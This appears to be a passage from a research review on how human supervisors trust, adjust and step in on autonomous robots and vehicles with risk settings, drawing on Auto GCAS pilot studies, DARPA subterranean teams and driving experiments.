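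A risk setting changes which errors the supervisor sees. At a cautious setting, the robot in the mine often refuses ground it could have crossed, and the supervisor notices every detour. At a bold setting, it makes fewer detours but occasionally falls. Suppose the cautious setting causes a needless detour every ten minutes and the bold setting causes a fall every fifty hours. In an eight-hour shift, the supervisor would see about 48 needless detours at the cautious setting, but would have an 85 per cent chance of seeing no falls at the bold one. The robot would look less competent at the cautious setting, so the supervisor might well turn the slider towards bold.

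### How trust follows good and bad performance

Williams, Chapman and colleagues (2025), in *Trust Modeling and Estimation in Human-Autonomy Interactions*, studied supervisors' trust in a team of robots they could adjust during a mission. Each of 51 participants supervised a simulated ring of robots searching a square 50 km across for 30 survivors. Participants used a slider to set the ring's radius between 1 and 10 km. A wide ring moved faster and could cover more ground before the fuel ran out, but a narrow one was better at confirming survivors because detection improved when more than one robot came within 2 km of a person.

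The slider traded speed against thoroughness, and no robot was in danger, so it was not strictly a risk setting. But the participants' job was similar to that of the supervisor in the mine, because they had to choose a value, watch the results and decide whether to change it. They also solved subtraction problems and reported whenever their trust rose or fell, in steps of 5 percentage points. The simulation paused if they reported nothing for 45 seconds.

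Williams and colleagues described each person's trust with a simple formula:

next trust = a × current trust + b × performance + c

Performance is how fast the team has recently found survivors, relative to what the supervisor might expect from the search so far. It is positive when the team beats that expectation and negative when it falls short. Each person has one set of values for a, b and c when performance is positive and another when it is negative, so the formula can describe someone who loses trust faster than they gain it.

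The researchers then sorted people into three groups using only the two values of a, which determine how much of the current trust carries over to the next moment. They called 59.2 per cent "ambivalent", 32.6 per cent "pessimistic" and 8.2 per cent "optimistic". The pessimistic group lost trust quickly and gained it slowly, and the optimistic group did the reverse. The percentages correspond to 29, 16 and only 4 people out of 49, although 51 took part.

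The group labels can mislead. The ambivalent group responded equally to good and bad performance only in terms of a. Their value of b was 24.2 when the team fell short of expectations and 8.88 when it exceeded them, so a shortfall moved their trust about 2.7 times as much as an equally large success. The pessimistic group's values of b were slightly negative, which taken alone would mean that trust fell when the robots found survivors faster. This is probably a side effect of fitting a simple formula to complicated human behavior.

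Some people may react differently from one session to the next. Williams and colleagues think this is why formulas fitted to individuals sometimes predicted trust in the second session less well than formulas fitted to a group. Designers should therefore be wary of labelling a supervisor a pessimist after one shift.

The slider also makes the cause of a bad result unclear. A participant who chose too wide a ring would confirm few survivors and might trust the robots less, even though the participant set the radius. Similarly, if a robot gets stuck, a supervisor with a risk setting may not know whether the planner chose badly or correctly followed a setting that didn't suit the mine.

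### Auto GCAS: rescuing pilots without annoying them

In May 2016, a student pilot lost consciousness while turning an F-16 at nearly nine times the force of gravity above Arizona. The aircraft dived from over 17,000 feet to under 8,000 in less than ten seconds. An automated cockpit voice warned about the altitude, and the student's instructor called over the radio three times. The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) then rolled the wings level and pulled the aircraft out of the dive less than 3,000 feet above the ground (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems*, 2022).

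Auto GCAS shows how skilled people come to trust automation that can overrule them and whose behavior they can adjust. It is a form of run-time assurance, not a mission planner, and it takes control from the pilot only when a crash is imminent. Pilots can choose between a normal mode and a minimum mode, which gives less protection but causes fewer nuisance activations. They can also switch the system off.

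The software projects the aircraft's path over a digital map of the terrain. If the path leads into the ground, it recovers the aircraft at the last second and hands control back as soon as the danger has passed. Niedober, Ho and colleagues trace its thirty-year development in *Influence of Cultural, Organizational and Automation Factors on Human-Automation Trust*. The designers worked from three principles in order of priority: do no harm, do not impede the pilot, and avoid collision. Avoiding collision came last because nuisance warnings had led pilots to turn off earlier ground-warning systems, which left them without that protection.

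To find out what pilots would count as a nuisance, the developers asked them to fly towards terrain in various conditions and pull up when they reached their own comfort limit. The pilots then rated their anxiety, which showed whether they had pulled up earlier or later than they meant to. The tests produced a single limit, under which a recovery was acceptable if it was aggressive and began no more than 1.5 seconds before the last moment when the aircraft could still clear the ground.

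Earlier developers tried to define a nuisance by height above the ground. Time works better because it accounts for speed. In 1.5 seconds, an aircraft covers about 310 m at 400 knots but about 190 m at 250 knots, so a fixed distance that suited one speed would be wrong for the other.

The 1.5-second limit also explains why a better warning would not have solved the problem. Even a pilot who is aware of the situation needs at least 2 seconds to consistently begin a proper recovery, so a warning that leaves enough time comes at least half a second too early and is a nuisance. Niedober and colleagues conclude that a nuisance-free warning system is impossible, so the designers had to automate the recovery. All the errors in the terrain map, the position sensors and the predicted recovery also had to fit within the 1.5 seconds. If the errors had been larger, the designers would have had to accept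 either more nuisance activations or less protection.

### What the pilots trusted

*Trust-Based Analysis of an Air Force Collision Avoidance System* (Lyons, Ho and colleagues, 2015) reports on surveys and interviews with 15 test pilots who had experience with Auto GCAS. They trusted the system mainly because it avoided false alarms. Fighter pilots did not want automation to interfere with a mission, and they became much more accepting of it once they believed it wouldn't.

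The pilots' knowledge of the system's reliability also affected their trust. Its designers aimed for a system that would have prevented up to 98 per cent of past accidents of this kind, and the pilots had seen it work in tests. They liked the recovery, a wings-level pull-up at five times the force of gravity, because it matches their training. Two arrowheads on the head-up display made the system more predictable. They move towards each other as a collision approaches and meet when the recovery begins.

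A pilot is reassured by a recovery that resembles what they would have done, and rightly so, because pulling up is the correct way to avoid the ground. At the fork in the mine, the right choice isn't obvious. If the robot takes the rubble and the supervisor would have done the same, the supervisor learns that they share a preference, but not that the rubble is safe, so a supervisor with poor judgement will place a lot of trust in a planner that shares it.

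Reputation affected pilots' trust in Auto GCAS before they had flown with it. Koltai, Ho and colleagues, in *Influence of Cultural, Organizational, and Automation Capability on Human Automation Trust*, found that pilots trusted the system more because they thought well of its engineers. They were also more likely to trust a new technology if a fellow pilot presented it. But a crash led to gossip that the system didn't work, even though the aircraft wasn't fitted with it. Some pilots believed they had flown with Auto GCAS when they had used a different system. Koltai and colleagues blame this partly on similar names and heavy use of acronyms. A vehicle with modes called "fast", "bold" and "expedite" could cause the same confusion.

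Koltai and colleagues also asked pilots to mark their initial and then their current trust on a graph. A diagonal line represented trust that matched the system's capability. The 11 pilots who completed the graph tended to start below the line and move close to it with experience, but stay slightly under it. They described this remaining scepticism as healthy and as part of their training.

The engineers who worked on Auto GCAS had to guess how pilots would rate their own trust in the system. One engineer gave two ratings, one for the pilots' trust that the system would save the aircraft and one for their trust that it would stay out of the way. The distinction is useful for any vehicle with a risk setting, because changing the setting can raise one kind of trust while lowering the other.

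### Flying lower because the system is there

Auto GCAS was designed on the assumption that pilots would fly as they did before they had it. Three of the 15 pilots said that having it would change how they flew, and one said he flew lower more comfortably with it. Lyons and colleagues warn that pilots who believe the system will always save them might fly more aggressively and treat it as a combat tool.

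The 98 per cent figure also depends on that assumption, because it comes from accidents in aircraft without the system. Suppose that 100 aircraft would have hit the ground without Auto GCAS and that it saves 98 of them. If pilots flew more boldly and got into twice as many of these situations, four aircraft would be lost instead of two, still far fewer than 100. The benefit would disappear only if bolder flying made such situations 50 times as common. The greater worry is that pilots might get into situations unlike the historical ones, where the system could save far fewer than 98 per cent.

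The arrowheads made Auto GCAS easier to predict, and so easier to trust, and they can help pilots recover before the system has to. But they could also encourage misuse, because pilots can read them as a gauge of how much closer to the ground they can fly. Test pilots disagreed about whether the display should be on by default. Those who tested the system during development typically wanted it off, while those who tested it for operational use wanted it on.

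Other pilots were at risk of underreliance. Several thought the system would be good for their colleagues but that they themselves were too competent to need it. This fits Lee and Moray's finding, since a pilot with very high self-confidence has little reason to use even a system they trust. Underreliance matters more for Auto GCAS than for most automation, because even an excellent pilot can lose consciousness.

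### What the interviews cannot show

*A Longitudinal Field Study of Auto-GCAS Acceptance and Trust* (Ho, Sadler and colleagues, 2017) reports the first year of a study of F-16 pilots in ordinary service, who had not necessarily helped to develop the system. Pilots generally received Auto GCAS well, stayed healthily sceptical and gained trust in it as it saved lives. When it had faults, they blamed the hardware. They also reported that activations did not harm reputation, which the researchers had not expected. The concern about the arrowheads remained, since pilots' accounts suggested that the display could change how they flew.

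These findings are believable partly because pilots with different experience reported similar things. But the studies by Lyons and by Koltai appear to describe the same 15 test pilots, so their agreement shouldn't count as independent confirmation. Some of the researchers also worked for organisations that had developed or tested the system. Koltai and colleagues accept that including pilots from the development programme may have made the results too positive, and that interviews cannot show what caused the pilots' trust.

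The trust graph has a subtler weakness. Pilots judged both their own trust and the system's capability, so a mark near the diagonal shows only that a pilot's trust matched their own opinion of the system. If that opinion was wrong, the pilot's trust could be badly calibrated even with a mark on the diagonal. Pilots also marked their earlier trust from memory, after learning how well the system worked.

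Interviews are even weaker evidence about reliance. A pilot who says they trust Auto GCAS might still switch it off for a demanding exercise, and one who says it hasn't changed their flying might be flying lower without noticing. Records of how often pilots chose the minimum mode or switched the system off, and of how low they flew, would show reliance more directly. Koltai and colleagues propose a simulator experiment to compare how low pilots fly with and without the arrowheads.

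### When more is at stake

People might rely less on automation simply because they have more to lose. *Evaluating factors that affect trust calibration* (Shaw, 2022) describes a US Air Force-funded experiment on this. Each of the 30 participants received $50 and stood to lose either $10 or $40 of it if they scored below a set standard. For seven minutes, each participant used four drones to defend one zone while an automated partner used another four to defend a second zone. Participants could also destroy enemies in the partner's zone.

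Participants with $40 at stake stepped in more often than those with $10 at stake. Fewer enemies got past their defences, but they didn't score significantly higher, and the scoring rules help to explain why. For a red enemy in the partner's zone, the participant gained 50 points if the partner destroyed it, gained 30 if they destroyed it themselves, and lost 30 if it got through. Assuming that participants always hit the target, stepping in was worthwhile only when the partner's chance of success was below 75 per cent. At 75 per cent, leaving the partner alone also earned an average of 0.75 × 50 − 0.25 × 30 = 30 points. The threshold is the same for the other type of enemy, and the amount of money at stake does not change it.

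Shaw treats the additional interventions as a sign of lower trust and suggests that people may rely too little on automation when the stakes are high. That could be right, but people with $40 to lose may also have tried harder. The partner was equally skilled at both stakes, but moving the slider to a bold setting in the mine would both raise the stakes and make the robot more likely to fall, so closer supervision would be sensible there.

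How much a supervisor watches the vehicle is a similarly ambiguous sign of trust. Muir and Moray's operators watched automation less when they trusted it, so monitoring can indicate trust without the need to question the supervisor. But the supervisor in the mine might watch a robot they trust very closely because it carries the only radio relay, or ignore one they distrust because they are busy with another. Monitoring is a better guide to trust when the workload and the stakes stay the same.

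Smith and Schnell (2026), in *Calibrating Pilot Awareness in Autonomous Combat Aircraft*, measured where pilots looked during live combat manoeuvres. Autonomous agents appeared to be flying the aircraft while the pilots worked on other combat-related tasks. When a system helped the pilots divide their attention, they performed better on these tasks, trusted the autonomy more and had a lower mental workload.

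This setting is more realistic than a desktop game, but the study compared flying with and without the attention system, so it doesn't show how raised stakes affect trust. The pilots' trust rose, but that doesn't show it became better calibrated.

### Carrying trust from a cautious setting to a bold one

Suppose the robot in the mine completes 40 routes at a cautious setting without falling, and the supervisor then moves the slider to bold to save time. Those routes provide almost no evidence about how the robot handles loose rubble, because the cautious planner kept it off rubble. The more consistently a planner avoids dangerous ground, the less the supervisor learns about how the robot would cope there.

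Some of the supervisor's trust should still carry over, because a change of setting doesn't replace the robot's sensors or its legs.

| What the supervisor saw at the cautious setting | How far it applies at the bold setting |
|---|---|
| The robot reported its position correctly | Mostly, unless it enters areas where its sensors work badly |
| It followed its planned path closely on flat ground | On flat ground, but not necessarily on rubble |
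| It never fell | Very little, because it avoided the places where it was likely to fall |
| Its estimates of travel time were accurate | Only if the estimates are also accurate for rough ground |

A supervisor with a single overall impression of the robot would miss these differences. Shaw describes another experiment, with 161 students, that shows how easily people form such an impression. Each student supervised four simulated drones while software labelled vehicles in their photographs as friendly or enemy. Students could look at a photograph for up to 2.5 seconds or accept the label without looking. For some students, one drone's labels were right only 70 per cent of the time, while the other three drones' labels were always right.

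Students who didn't know that one of the four drones was unreliable trusted all four about equally and checked them about equally often. Those who knew each drone's accuracy and received feedback after every answer rated the unreliable drone as less trustworthy. This information had much less effect on their performance, which followed a similar pattern across the drones with or without it.

Muir and Moray found that distrust of one function of an automatic component reduced trust in another function of the same component, but did not spread to independent components. Two settings of one planner are probably more like two functions of the same component, so supervisors may well treat them alike. But in both experiments, distrust spread from something unreliable. The supervisor in the mine would make the opposite mistake by extending trust to something less reliable.

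A driving experiment resembles a change of risk setting more closely. Correa-Jullian, Han and colleagues (2026), in *The Impact of Trust in Automation on Safety Outcomes*, analysed 50 people's reactions to a simulated car that began to follow the vehicle ahead too closely. The car normally kept more than 7 seconds away from a collision. At a random point in each drive, it cut this margin to 3.5 seconds without announcing it. On half the drives, a warning appeared when the margin fell below 5 seconds.

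Trust averaged 4.66 out of 7 after drives with the warning and 3.90 after drives without it. The share of participants who agreed at least slightly that they would feel safe in an automated car fell from 74 per cent before the session to 28 per cent afterwards. The change would have looked to the driver much like an unannounced switch to a riskier setting.

The drivers had not chosen the shorter distance, though, and the researchers designed it as a failure. The results therefore show how people react once they notice bolder behaviour, but not how much they trust a bold setting before anything has gone wrong. None of these experiments let people watch a planner succeed at a cautious setting, switched it to a bold one, and measured how much of their trust and reliance carried over. Auto GCAS has two modes that could be compared for this effect, but Lyons and Koltai report pilots' trust in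 the system as a whole. There are good reasons to expect supervisors to mistakenly carry trust over from a cautious setting to a bold one, but these studies don't show how often they do.

A designer could make it less likely by keeping a separate record for each setting and type of ground. Next to the slider, the screen in the mine might show "Cautious: 40 routes, none on rubble" and "Bold: no routes yet". Shaw's results suggest that this would improve supervisors' beliefs about each setting more than it would improve their decisions.

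## Changing the setting or stepping in during a mission

Suppose the robot in the mine has been searching at a cautious setting for twenty minutes when it stops at the mouth of a wet passage. The supervisor could move the slider towards bold, send the robot to the other chamber, order it through this one passage, steer it by hand or wait. The wrong choice can leave the real problem in place, so it helps to go through the decision in order:

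1. Notice that the conditions, the priorities or the vehicle's behaviour have changed.
2. Decide whether the fault lies in the risk posture, the goal or the planner's picture of the world.
3. Choose between a new setting, a new goal, a single override, taking control and stopping.
4. Check that the change had the intended effect.
5. Return to the default setting once the reason for the change has passed.

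If a fall or collision is seconds away, the supervisor should stop the vehicle or take control before looking for the cause. Each experiment on intervention tests only one or two of these steps, so this order is based more on reasoning than on measurement.

### Noticing a change

Some changes reach the supervisor before they reach the planner. If someone radios that a person is missing in the far chamber, the priorities have changed, but the vehicle's sensors won't detect that. A change in the vehicle's behaviour is harder to judge, because people mostly notice when it stops moving.

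In *Influence of Operator Expertise on Robot Supervision and Intervention* (2026), Jiang, Sikka and colleagues asked 27 people to supervise a simulated robot exploring four tunnel systems. Participants could intervene once per run by placing a waypoint for the robot to drive to. In three of the runs the robot got visibly stuck. In the other it kept moving, but at a junction it chose a long tunnel it had already explored over a shorter one it hadn't. Only a few participants recognised and corrected that mistake.

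People also step in when a stationary vehicle is doing nothing wrong. In *Do Not Adjust Your Set!* (Bogg and Birrell, 2026), 24 people monitored videos of three to nine automated cars at a time and called for another operator when a car seemed to need help. The longer a car stood still, the more likely they were to call (correlation 0.83). More than half of the unnecessary calls came while passengers were getting in or out, when stops were long and participants couldn't tell how the boarding was going.

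A supervisor therefore needs to know what the vehicle should be doing at that moment. A minute's pause is normal if the plan includes a minute to scan the passage. Conlon and colleagues' quick check, which compares the robot's actual position with its predicted one, would be a better prompt than a pause alone.

### Posture, goal or picture of the world

The same stop at the wet passage could have three causes, and each needs a different remedy.

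| What the supervisor finds | Where the fault lies | What to change |
|---|---|---|
| The map is right, but the planner refuses a danger worth accepting, or accepts one that isn't | Risk posture | The risk setting, or a single decision |
| The search would be a waste of time even if the robot completed it safely | Goal | The destination or the order of tasks |
| The camera shows something the map lacks, or the map shows an obstacle that isn't there | Picture of the world | The map, if the software allows it; otherwise the supervisor steers or stops |

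A what-if query can help separate these causes. If the robot would still not take the passage at the boldest setting, the posture probably isn't the cause. The supervisor can then ask which constraint rules the passage out and compare the answer with the camera image.

Team MARBLE, from the University of Colorado Boulder, encountered two of these faults in the 2021 final of DARPA's underground robotics competition, where one supervisor was responsible for four robots. Early in the run, the supervisor steered a robot through a narrow cave. Biggie and Heckman explain in *Towards Reducing Human Supervision in Fielded Multi-Agent Systems* that the autonomy had not chosen this route itself, because a robot is more likely to fail in a narrow space. The supervisor saw the same danger but thought it worth accepting, so the disagreement was about how much risk to take.

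Later the supervisor steered another robot through fog because there might be a large unexplored area behind it. Biggie and Heckman think the autonomy could have handled this better if it had been able to identify the fog. The fault was in the robot's perception, and allowing more risk does little to help a robot that maps fog as a wall.

### Why caution does not help with a missed hazard

A supervisor who feels uneasy about a route will naturally turn the slider towards cautious. The slider changes only how the planner treats the hazards and uncertainties in its map, so a more cautious setting works if the planner has given a detected danger too little weight, but not if it hasn't detected the danger.

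Suppose the flat passage contains a hole that the sensors have misread as solid ground. The planner rates the passage at 0.05, with a standard deviation of 0.02, and the rubble at 0.25, with a standard deviation of 0.10. Under the cave robots' formula, raising the risk level from 0.1 to 0.9 changes the passage's rating from about 0.05 to 0.09 and the rubble's from about 0.27 to 0.43. The extra caution penalizes the rubble much more than the passage, so a robot that would have taken the short route over the rubble may now take the passage and walk into the hole.

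A more cautious setting helps when the planner's map records that the ground is poorly measured. It can also help if it slows the robot, because the sensors then have more time to detect a hole. The supervisor shouldn't count on either. If the camera shows a hole that isn't on the map, the supervisor should stop the robot, then mark the hole as forbidden ground or steer around it.

A planner's caution offers little protection against an obstacle the car has not detected, as a 2018 crash in Mountain View, California, shows. Fox Business' *Tesla car using ‘Autopilot’ accelerated before fatal crash* reports federal investigators' preliminary findings that the car did not properly detect a highway barrier and sped up from 62 to 70.8 mph in the last three seconds. A lower speed setting would have made the impact less severe, but it would not have helped the car detect the barrier.

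The vehicle may also fail to warn the supervisor about such gaps. A US federal investigation of Tesla's self-driving feature began with crashes in which the feature failed to alert drivers to take over in fog and other poor visibility, according to AP's *Fed probe suggests Tesla’s self-driving feature wasn’t to blame in crash* (2026).

### Choosing what to change

Once the supervisor has a likely cause, the best response is usually the one that fixes it while changing the least.

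| Response | When it fits | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| New setting | The planner weighs danger wrongly for the mission as a whole | It also changes decisions about ground the supervisor hasn't considered |
| New goal | The robot is heading for the wrong place | It may abandon a search that was nearly finished |
| Single override | One place is an exception | The planner may have had a good reason |
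| Taking control | The supervisor can see what the planner can't | It needs a good radio link and nearly all of the supervisor's attention |
| Stopping | The cause is unclear and the vehicle can wait safely | A robot on a steep slope, or a car in traffic, may not be safe standing still |

For Team MARBLE's narrow cave, a single override was a better option than changing the robots' size settings. The team had deliberately set conservative values for the robots' height and width, which kept the planner from sending them into tight spaces. Smaller values would probably have let the planner send robots into the cave, but they would also have applied in every other tight space on the course.

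Operators can often redirect robots by giving them new goals instead of steering them. Robinson, Williams and colleagues (2022), in *Human-Robot Team Performance Compared to Full Robot Autonomy*, ran twelve half-hour searches on an outdoor course with teams of three or four robots. In six runs an expert operator could intervene freely, and in the other six the operator could only review the robots' reports of found objects. In the runs that allowed intervention, operators spent about 2 minutes steering, and for 70 per cent of the time the robots worked autonomously on tasks or areas the operator had prioritised.

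The supervised teams found 90 of the 96 hidden objects and the unsupervised teams found 81. They also covered about 11 per cent more ground and went longer between safety-related events. Most of the benefit seems to have come from a few difficult places. On one course, a new obstacle left a gap so narrow that the unsupervised robots couldn't get into the area beyond, while the operator in the matching run got a robot through. In routine conditions the two kinds of team did about equally well, and the operators found supervised runs significantly more demanding.

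Only two operators took part, each with about 100 earlier runs. Because they were experienced, the result is a fair estimate of what an expert adds but a poor guide to what a newly trained supervisor would.

### What Team MARBLE's interventions cost

*Flexible Supervised Autonomy for Exploration in Subterranean Environments* (2023) gives a timeline of Team MARBLE's 60-minute run, during which the supervisor took control five times. Two of these interventions, 4 minutes of steering through the narrow cave and almost 10 through the fog, opened up areas where the team scored 8 of its 18 points. The team finished third. The paper's text and a table differ on which intervention earned six points and which earned two, but the total is the same.

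The other three interventions achieved little. In two brief ones, the supervisor turned robots away from the course exit as a precaution, although the planner should not have sent them there anyway. In the third, the supervisor spent more than 3 minutes trying to walk a robot down a flight of stairs and failed because the radio link kept dropping.

A supervisor who is steering one robot has less time for the others. The cave intervention ended 7 minutes into the run and may have delayed the launch of the third robot, which the supervisor began 13 seconds later. At 39 minutes 46 seconds, the robot that had come through the fog slipped on a slick rock and fell. The supervisor had started on the stairs with a different robot 22 seconds earlier. Watching might not have prevented the fall, since people who walked the course afterwards slipped there too. The team also blames workload for three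 objects that the supervisor missed in the information from the robots.

Biggie and Heckman say the two long interventions significantly increased the area explored. That is very likely true, because the robots had not entered the cave or crossed the fog by themselves. But the team had only one scored run on that course, so nobody can tell how many points the supervisor would have gained by spending those 14 minutes on the rest of the fleet.

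### Stepping in too soon

Team MARBLE's supervisor had practised in many full-scale trials. Jiang and colleagues' participants included 11 novices, 11 people with moderate experience of AI or robotics, and 5 with substantial experience. Participants all saw the same prerecorded robot movements until they intervened. The researchers then simulated what the robot would have done with each person's waypoint.

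Novices intervened significantly earlier than the other groups. They rated their confidence at 7.0 out of 10 on average, about the same as the experienced group's 6.8 and well above the middle group's 4.2. But the robot did not cover significantly more ground after a novice's intervention than it did alone, and some novices made it do worse. The other two groups significantly improved on the robot's own performance.

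Where people sent the robot mattered as well as when. In one tunnel system, novices and people with moderate experience directed it into a narrow passage without realising how difficult it was. Experienced participants directed it away from where it had got stuck. They also gave it more time to recover by itself, and one thought afterwards that a little more patience might have been enough. In the run where the robot chose the wrong tunnel late, it did better alone than with human help.

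The confidence ratings came from only 19 people, and the analysis treats each person's four runs as if they came from four different people, which makes the differences look more certain than they are. Participants could also intervene only once, so anyone who stepped in early could not correct a bad waypoint, as a real supervisor could. Still, the study is a good reason not to treat a new supervisor's confidence as evidence of skill.

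A supervisor can avoid some premature interventions by learning how long the vehicle normally takes to free itself and waiting that long if it is safe. One participant with moderate experience followed a similar rule, giving the robot 10 to 20 seconds against a wall before stepping in.

### Entering a new risk bound halfway through

Choosing a new setting is harder than it looks if the setting is a bound on the probability of failure. Suppose the mission began with a bound of 1 per cent, which the planner divided among the legs of the route. The legs the robot has completed account for 0.6 per cent, so 0.4 per cent remains. The supervisor now enters 2 per cent.

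If the software applies the new limit to the whole mission, it subtracts the 0.6 per cent already used and leaves 1.4 per cent for the remaining legs. If it applies the limit only to the remaining legs, it leaves the full 2 per cent. The change multiplies the allowance for those legs by 3.5 in the first case and by 5 in the second, though the supervisor probably thinks of it as doubling the risk.

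| Number entered | Left for the rest, if it covers the whole mission | Left for the rest, if it covers only what remains |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | None: the completed legs have already used more than this | 0.5% |
| 1% (no change) | 0.4% | 1% |
| 2% | 1.4% | 2% |

In the first row, the most troubling case, a supervisor enters 0.5 per cent to make the robot more cautious. Under one reading, the planner has no risk left to allot and can't produce a plan. Under the other, the allowance rises from 0.4 to 0.5 per cent, so the robot takes more risk than before.

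The difference affects the route. If the robot had only one wall left to avoid and its position error had a standard deviation of 1 m, it would stay 2.65 m from the wall with 0.4 per cent remaining, 2.20 m with 1.4 per cent, and 2.05 m with 2 per cent.

Both readings are defensible. The robot has already survived the completed legs, so a supervisor deciding what to do next cares about the risk still ahead. An organisation that allows each mission a 2 per cent chance of failure cares about the total from launch to return. It would not want the allowance to reset each time someone changes the setting, because a supervisor who re-entered 1 per cent at the start of each of five legs could accept nearly 5 per cent in all. The screen could prevent the confusion by showing the current and new amounts before the supervisor confirms, for example "Risk left for this mission: 0.4% now, 1.4% after the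 change".

### Checking that the change took effect

A new setting has no effect until the command reaches the vehicle and the planner produces a new plan. If that takes 10 seconds and the robot walks at half a metre per second, it covers another 5 m under the old plan. A supervisor who sees no response may move the slider again, and the robot may then take much more risk than they wanted when both changes arrive. The screen should show separately whether the vehicle has received the setting and whether the current plan uses it.

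Frequent replanning makes it harder to see what effect a change of setting had. *Copiloting Autonomous Multi-Robot Missions* (Kaufmann, Trybula and colleagues, 2022) describes the scheduling software of CoSTAR, another team in the DARPA final. The software makes a new schedule at regular intervals, for example every 1.5 seconds, and also when the supervisor changes strategy. With so many new schedules, a supervisor could easily attribute a change to the slider when a new sensor reading caused it.

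The effect can also be abrupt, as at the fork in the mine. If the robot is halfway across the rubble when the route changes, the new plan may make it turn around there, on the most hazardous ground.

Turning the slider to cautious at that moment could be worse. A system like the cave robots' could then classify the ground under the robot and every way off it as impassable, and the robot might stop on the slope until its recovery routine relaxed the limits. The supervisor should change the setting while the robot is on firm ground before the hazard, or wait until it has finished crossing. The software can help by previewing the new plan from where the robot will be when the command arrives.

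The supervisor then has to check whether the change improved the result that prompted it. If the aim was to save ten minutes, the arrival time should now be earlier. If it isn't, the diagnosis was probably wrong, and the supervisor should restore the previous setting.

### Forgotten settings and mode confusion

A supervisor can easily forget to return to the default, because by then the problem that prompted the change has gone away. The supervisor might turn the slider to bold for one rubble crossing, answer a radio call, and forget to turn it back. Half an hour later, the robot takes a risk nobody intended. In Clare and colleagues' experiment, people who could select one priority at a time changed it about 28 times in 20 minutes, often enough that anyone could lose track of the current setting.

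A temporary setting should therefore end automatically, for example when the robot leaves the rubble or after ten minutes. It shouldn't end without notice in the middle of a crossing, for the reasons above. For a longer change, the screen can show the reason beside the setting, such as "Bold until the second chamber, because of the battery".

Mode confusion is a mistaken belief about which mode the automation is in. The grounding of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty* in 1995 is a documented case. The ship's satellite navigation receiver lost the signal from its antenna and switched to estimating the position from speed and heading. The autopilot kept steering by these estimates. The receiver showed the change only in small letters on its display, and the officers still treated the positions as satellite fixes.

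There are many chances to make the same mistake with a risk setting, for example when the cave robots' software lowers its own risk level to free a trapped robot. CoSTAR's scheduling software has a better rule for deadlines, which are a different kind of limit. When it can't find a schedule that meets them, it relaxes some and, in critical cases, notifies the supervisor.

Taking control can also leave people unsure of what the automation is doing. On 19 June 2026, a Tesla Model 3 left a residential street in Katy, Texas, and crashed into a house, killing a woman inside. The driver told police that the car's self-driving software was on, AP reports. According to preliminary findings in the US National Transportation Safety Board's *Passenger Vehicle Collision with Residence* (2026), the driver had engaged the system but then overrode it by pressing the accelerator to 100 per cent. The car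 was going faster than 70 mph when it crashed, on a street with a 30 mph limit.

These findings do not show that the driver was confused about the mode. According to The Next Web's *The driver who crashed a Tesla into a Texas home*, he also told police that he had passed out, and his phone contained searches such as "Tesla FSD not aggressive enough". The searches suggest that he wanted the car to drive more aggressively, but they don't explain why he pressed the pedal that evening. The Next Web concludes that the finding clears the software in this crash, but the NTSB has not yet determined the probable cause.

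The crash does show that an override can affect how a car drives much more than a change of setting can. Tesla's driving profiles adjust how assertively the car drives, whereas the accelerator let the driver go at more than twice the speed limit. Designers usually let human commands override the automation because the automation may be wrong, but a vehicle could still apply some hard limits to those commands. However, a limit that prevents a reckless act in one situation may block an emergency manoeuvre in another.

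### Alerts that hold people back

Bogg and Birrell's monitoring screen is an example of how an alert can affect the urge to step in. Each car's video had a coloured border. Green meant the car was not stopped, amber that it had stopped but would probably move again, and red that it might be stopped permanently. Amber appeared after the car had stood still for 10 seconds. A timer and short text message gave more detail.

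Participants intervened more often when the amber alert was left out of one long stop at the end of each trial. The researchers had left it out because they expected participants to miss more problems without it. The alert reduced unnecessary interventions, but it also reduced interventions when participants were supposed to call for help.

Bogg and Birrell explain this partly as a preference for action over waiting, which the alert weakens by suggesting that the car is aware of its situation. A simpler explanation, which may also be true, is that supervisors without the alert sensibly suspected a fault and called for help, because the border stayed green while the video showed a stationary car.

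The text messages influenced participants even more. When a car requested help, participants intervened 92 per cent of the time, and when it didn't, they left it alone 94 per cent of the time. The quality of supervision therefore depended heavily on whether the car had assessed its situation correctly.

Bogg and Birrell recommend a reassuring message when the vehicle is working as expected and no message when it is unsure. The reassuring message is a good idea, but silence is risky outside a simulation, because a vehicle that has lost its radio link also sends no message. Team MARBLE's robots sent a routine message about once a second, and most arrived within 5 per cent of the expected interval. A display that tracked such messages could show the supervisor within seconds that a silent robot had lost contact. When the vehicle is unsure, an explicit "I'm not sure" would be clearer than silence.

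### Offering a change or imposing it

Software that detects a problem can either make a change itself or prompt the supervisor to approve it. In *Designing Adaptive Automation for Aviation*, Vogl, Atchley and colleagues (2026) compared these approaches in a simulator study of 24 US Army aviators, who handled several tasks at once. The system estimated their workload and could take over tasks. It forced the handoff in some sessions and left it voluntary in others. The display either showed the automation's state and reasons or hid them.

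The aviators understood the situation much better when handoffs were voluntary, and their reliance on the automation was better calibrated. They also spent less time checking a task after handing it over. The display that showed reasons increased their workload, and combining it with forced handoffs gave the worst results overall.

Mercado and colleagues found no such increase in workload when they gave people more information about a recommended plan. The results may differ because their participants were there to evaluate plans, while Vogl's aviators had several other tasks to attend to. Vogl and colleagues recommend showing the explanation only when people ask for it. For a vehicle with a risk setting, the reasons for a change should be hidden in this way, but the setting itself should stay visible. A supervisor can read the word "Bold" very quickly, and hiding it would make mode confusion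 more likely.

The study was about handing over tasks, but its result probably also applies to changing the risk setting. In the mine, the software could offer the change: "Battery will run out before the second chamber. Use the bold setting for the next 50 m?" The supervisor would then know why the change was needed and that it had happened. An offer only works if the supervisor has time to answer it. Auto GCAS has to force its recovery because a pilot can't react in the second and a half available.

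### Vehicles that ask for help or lower their own autonomy

Most participants in Jiang and colleagues' study preferred the robot to ask for help when it needed it, and novices had the strongest preference. A robot that asked for help would relieve the supervisor of the procedure's first step, which people do badly.

*Learning to Optimize Autonomy in Competence-Aware Systems* (Basich, Svegliato and colleagues, 2020) describes a method for a vehicle to decide when to involve a person. For each action, the vehicle chooses among four levels of autonomy: a person does it, the vehicle asks for approval first, it acts while a person watches, or it acts alone. The vehicle learns from experience how often people approve, refuse or override its actions at each level. It then picks the plan with the lowest expected cost, counting the person's time.

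Suppose a request for approval costs the supervisor in the mine 1 minute, and an override costs 10 minutes because the supervisor has to steer the robot out. If the supervisor overrides 1 crossing in 20, acting without approval costs an average of half a minute, so the robot should go ahead under supervision. If the supervisor overrides 1 in 5, it costs 2 minutes, so the robot should ask first. The two options cost the same at 1 in 10. (A full calculation would include the cost of a refusal and of falls that the supervisor fails to prevent.)

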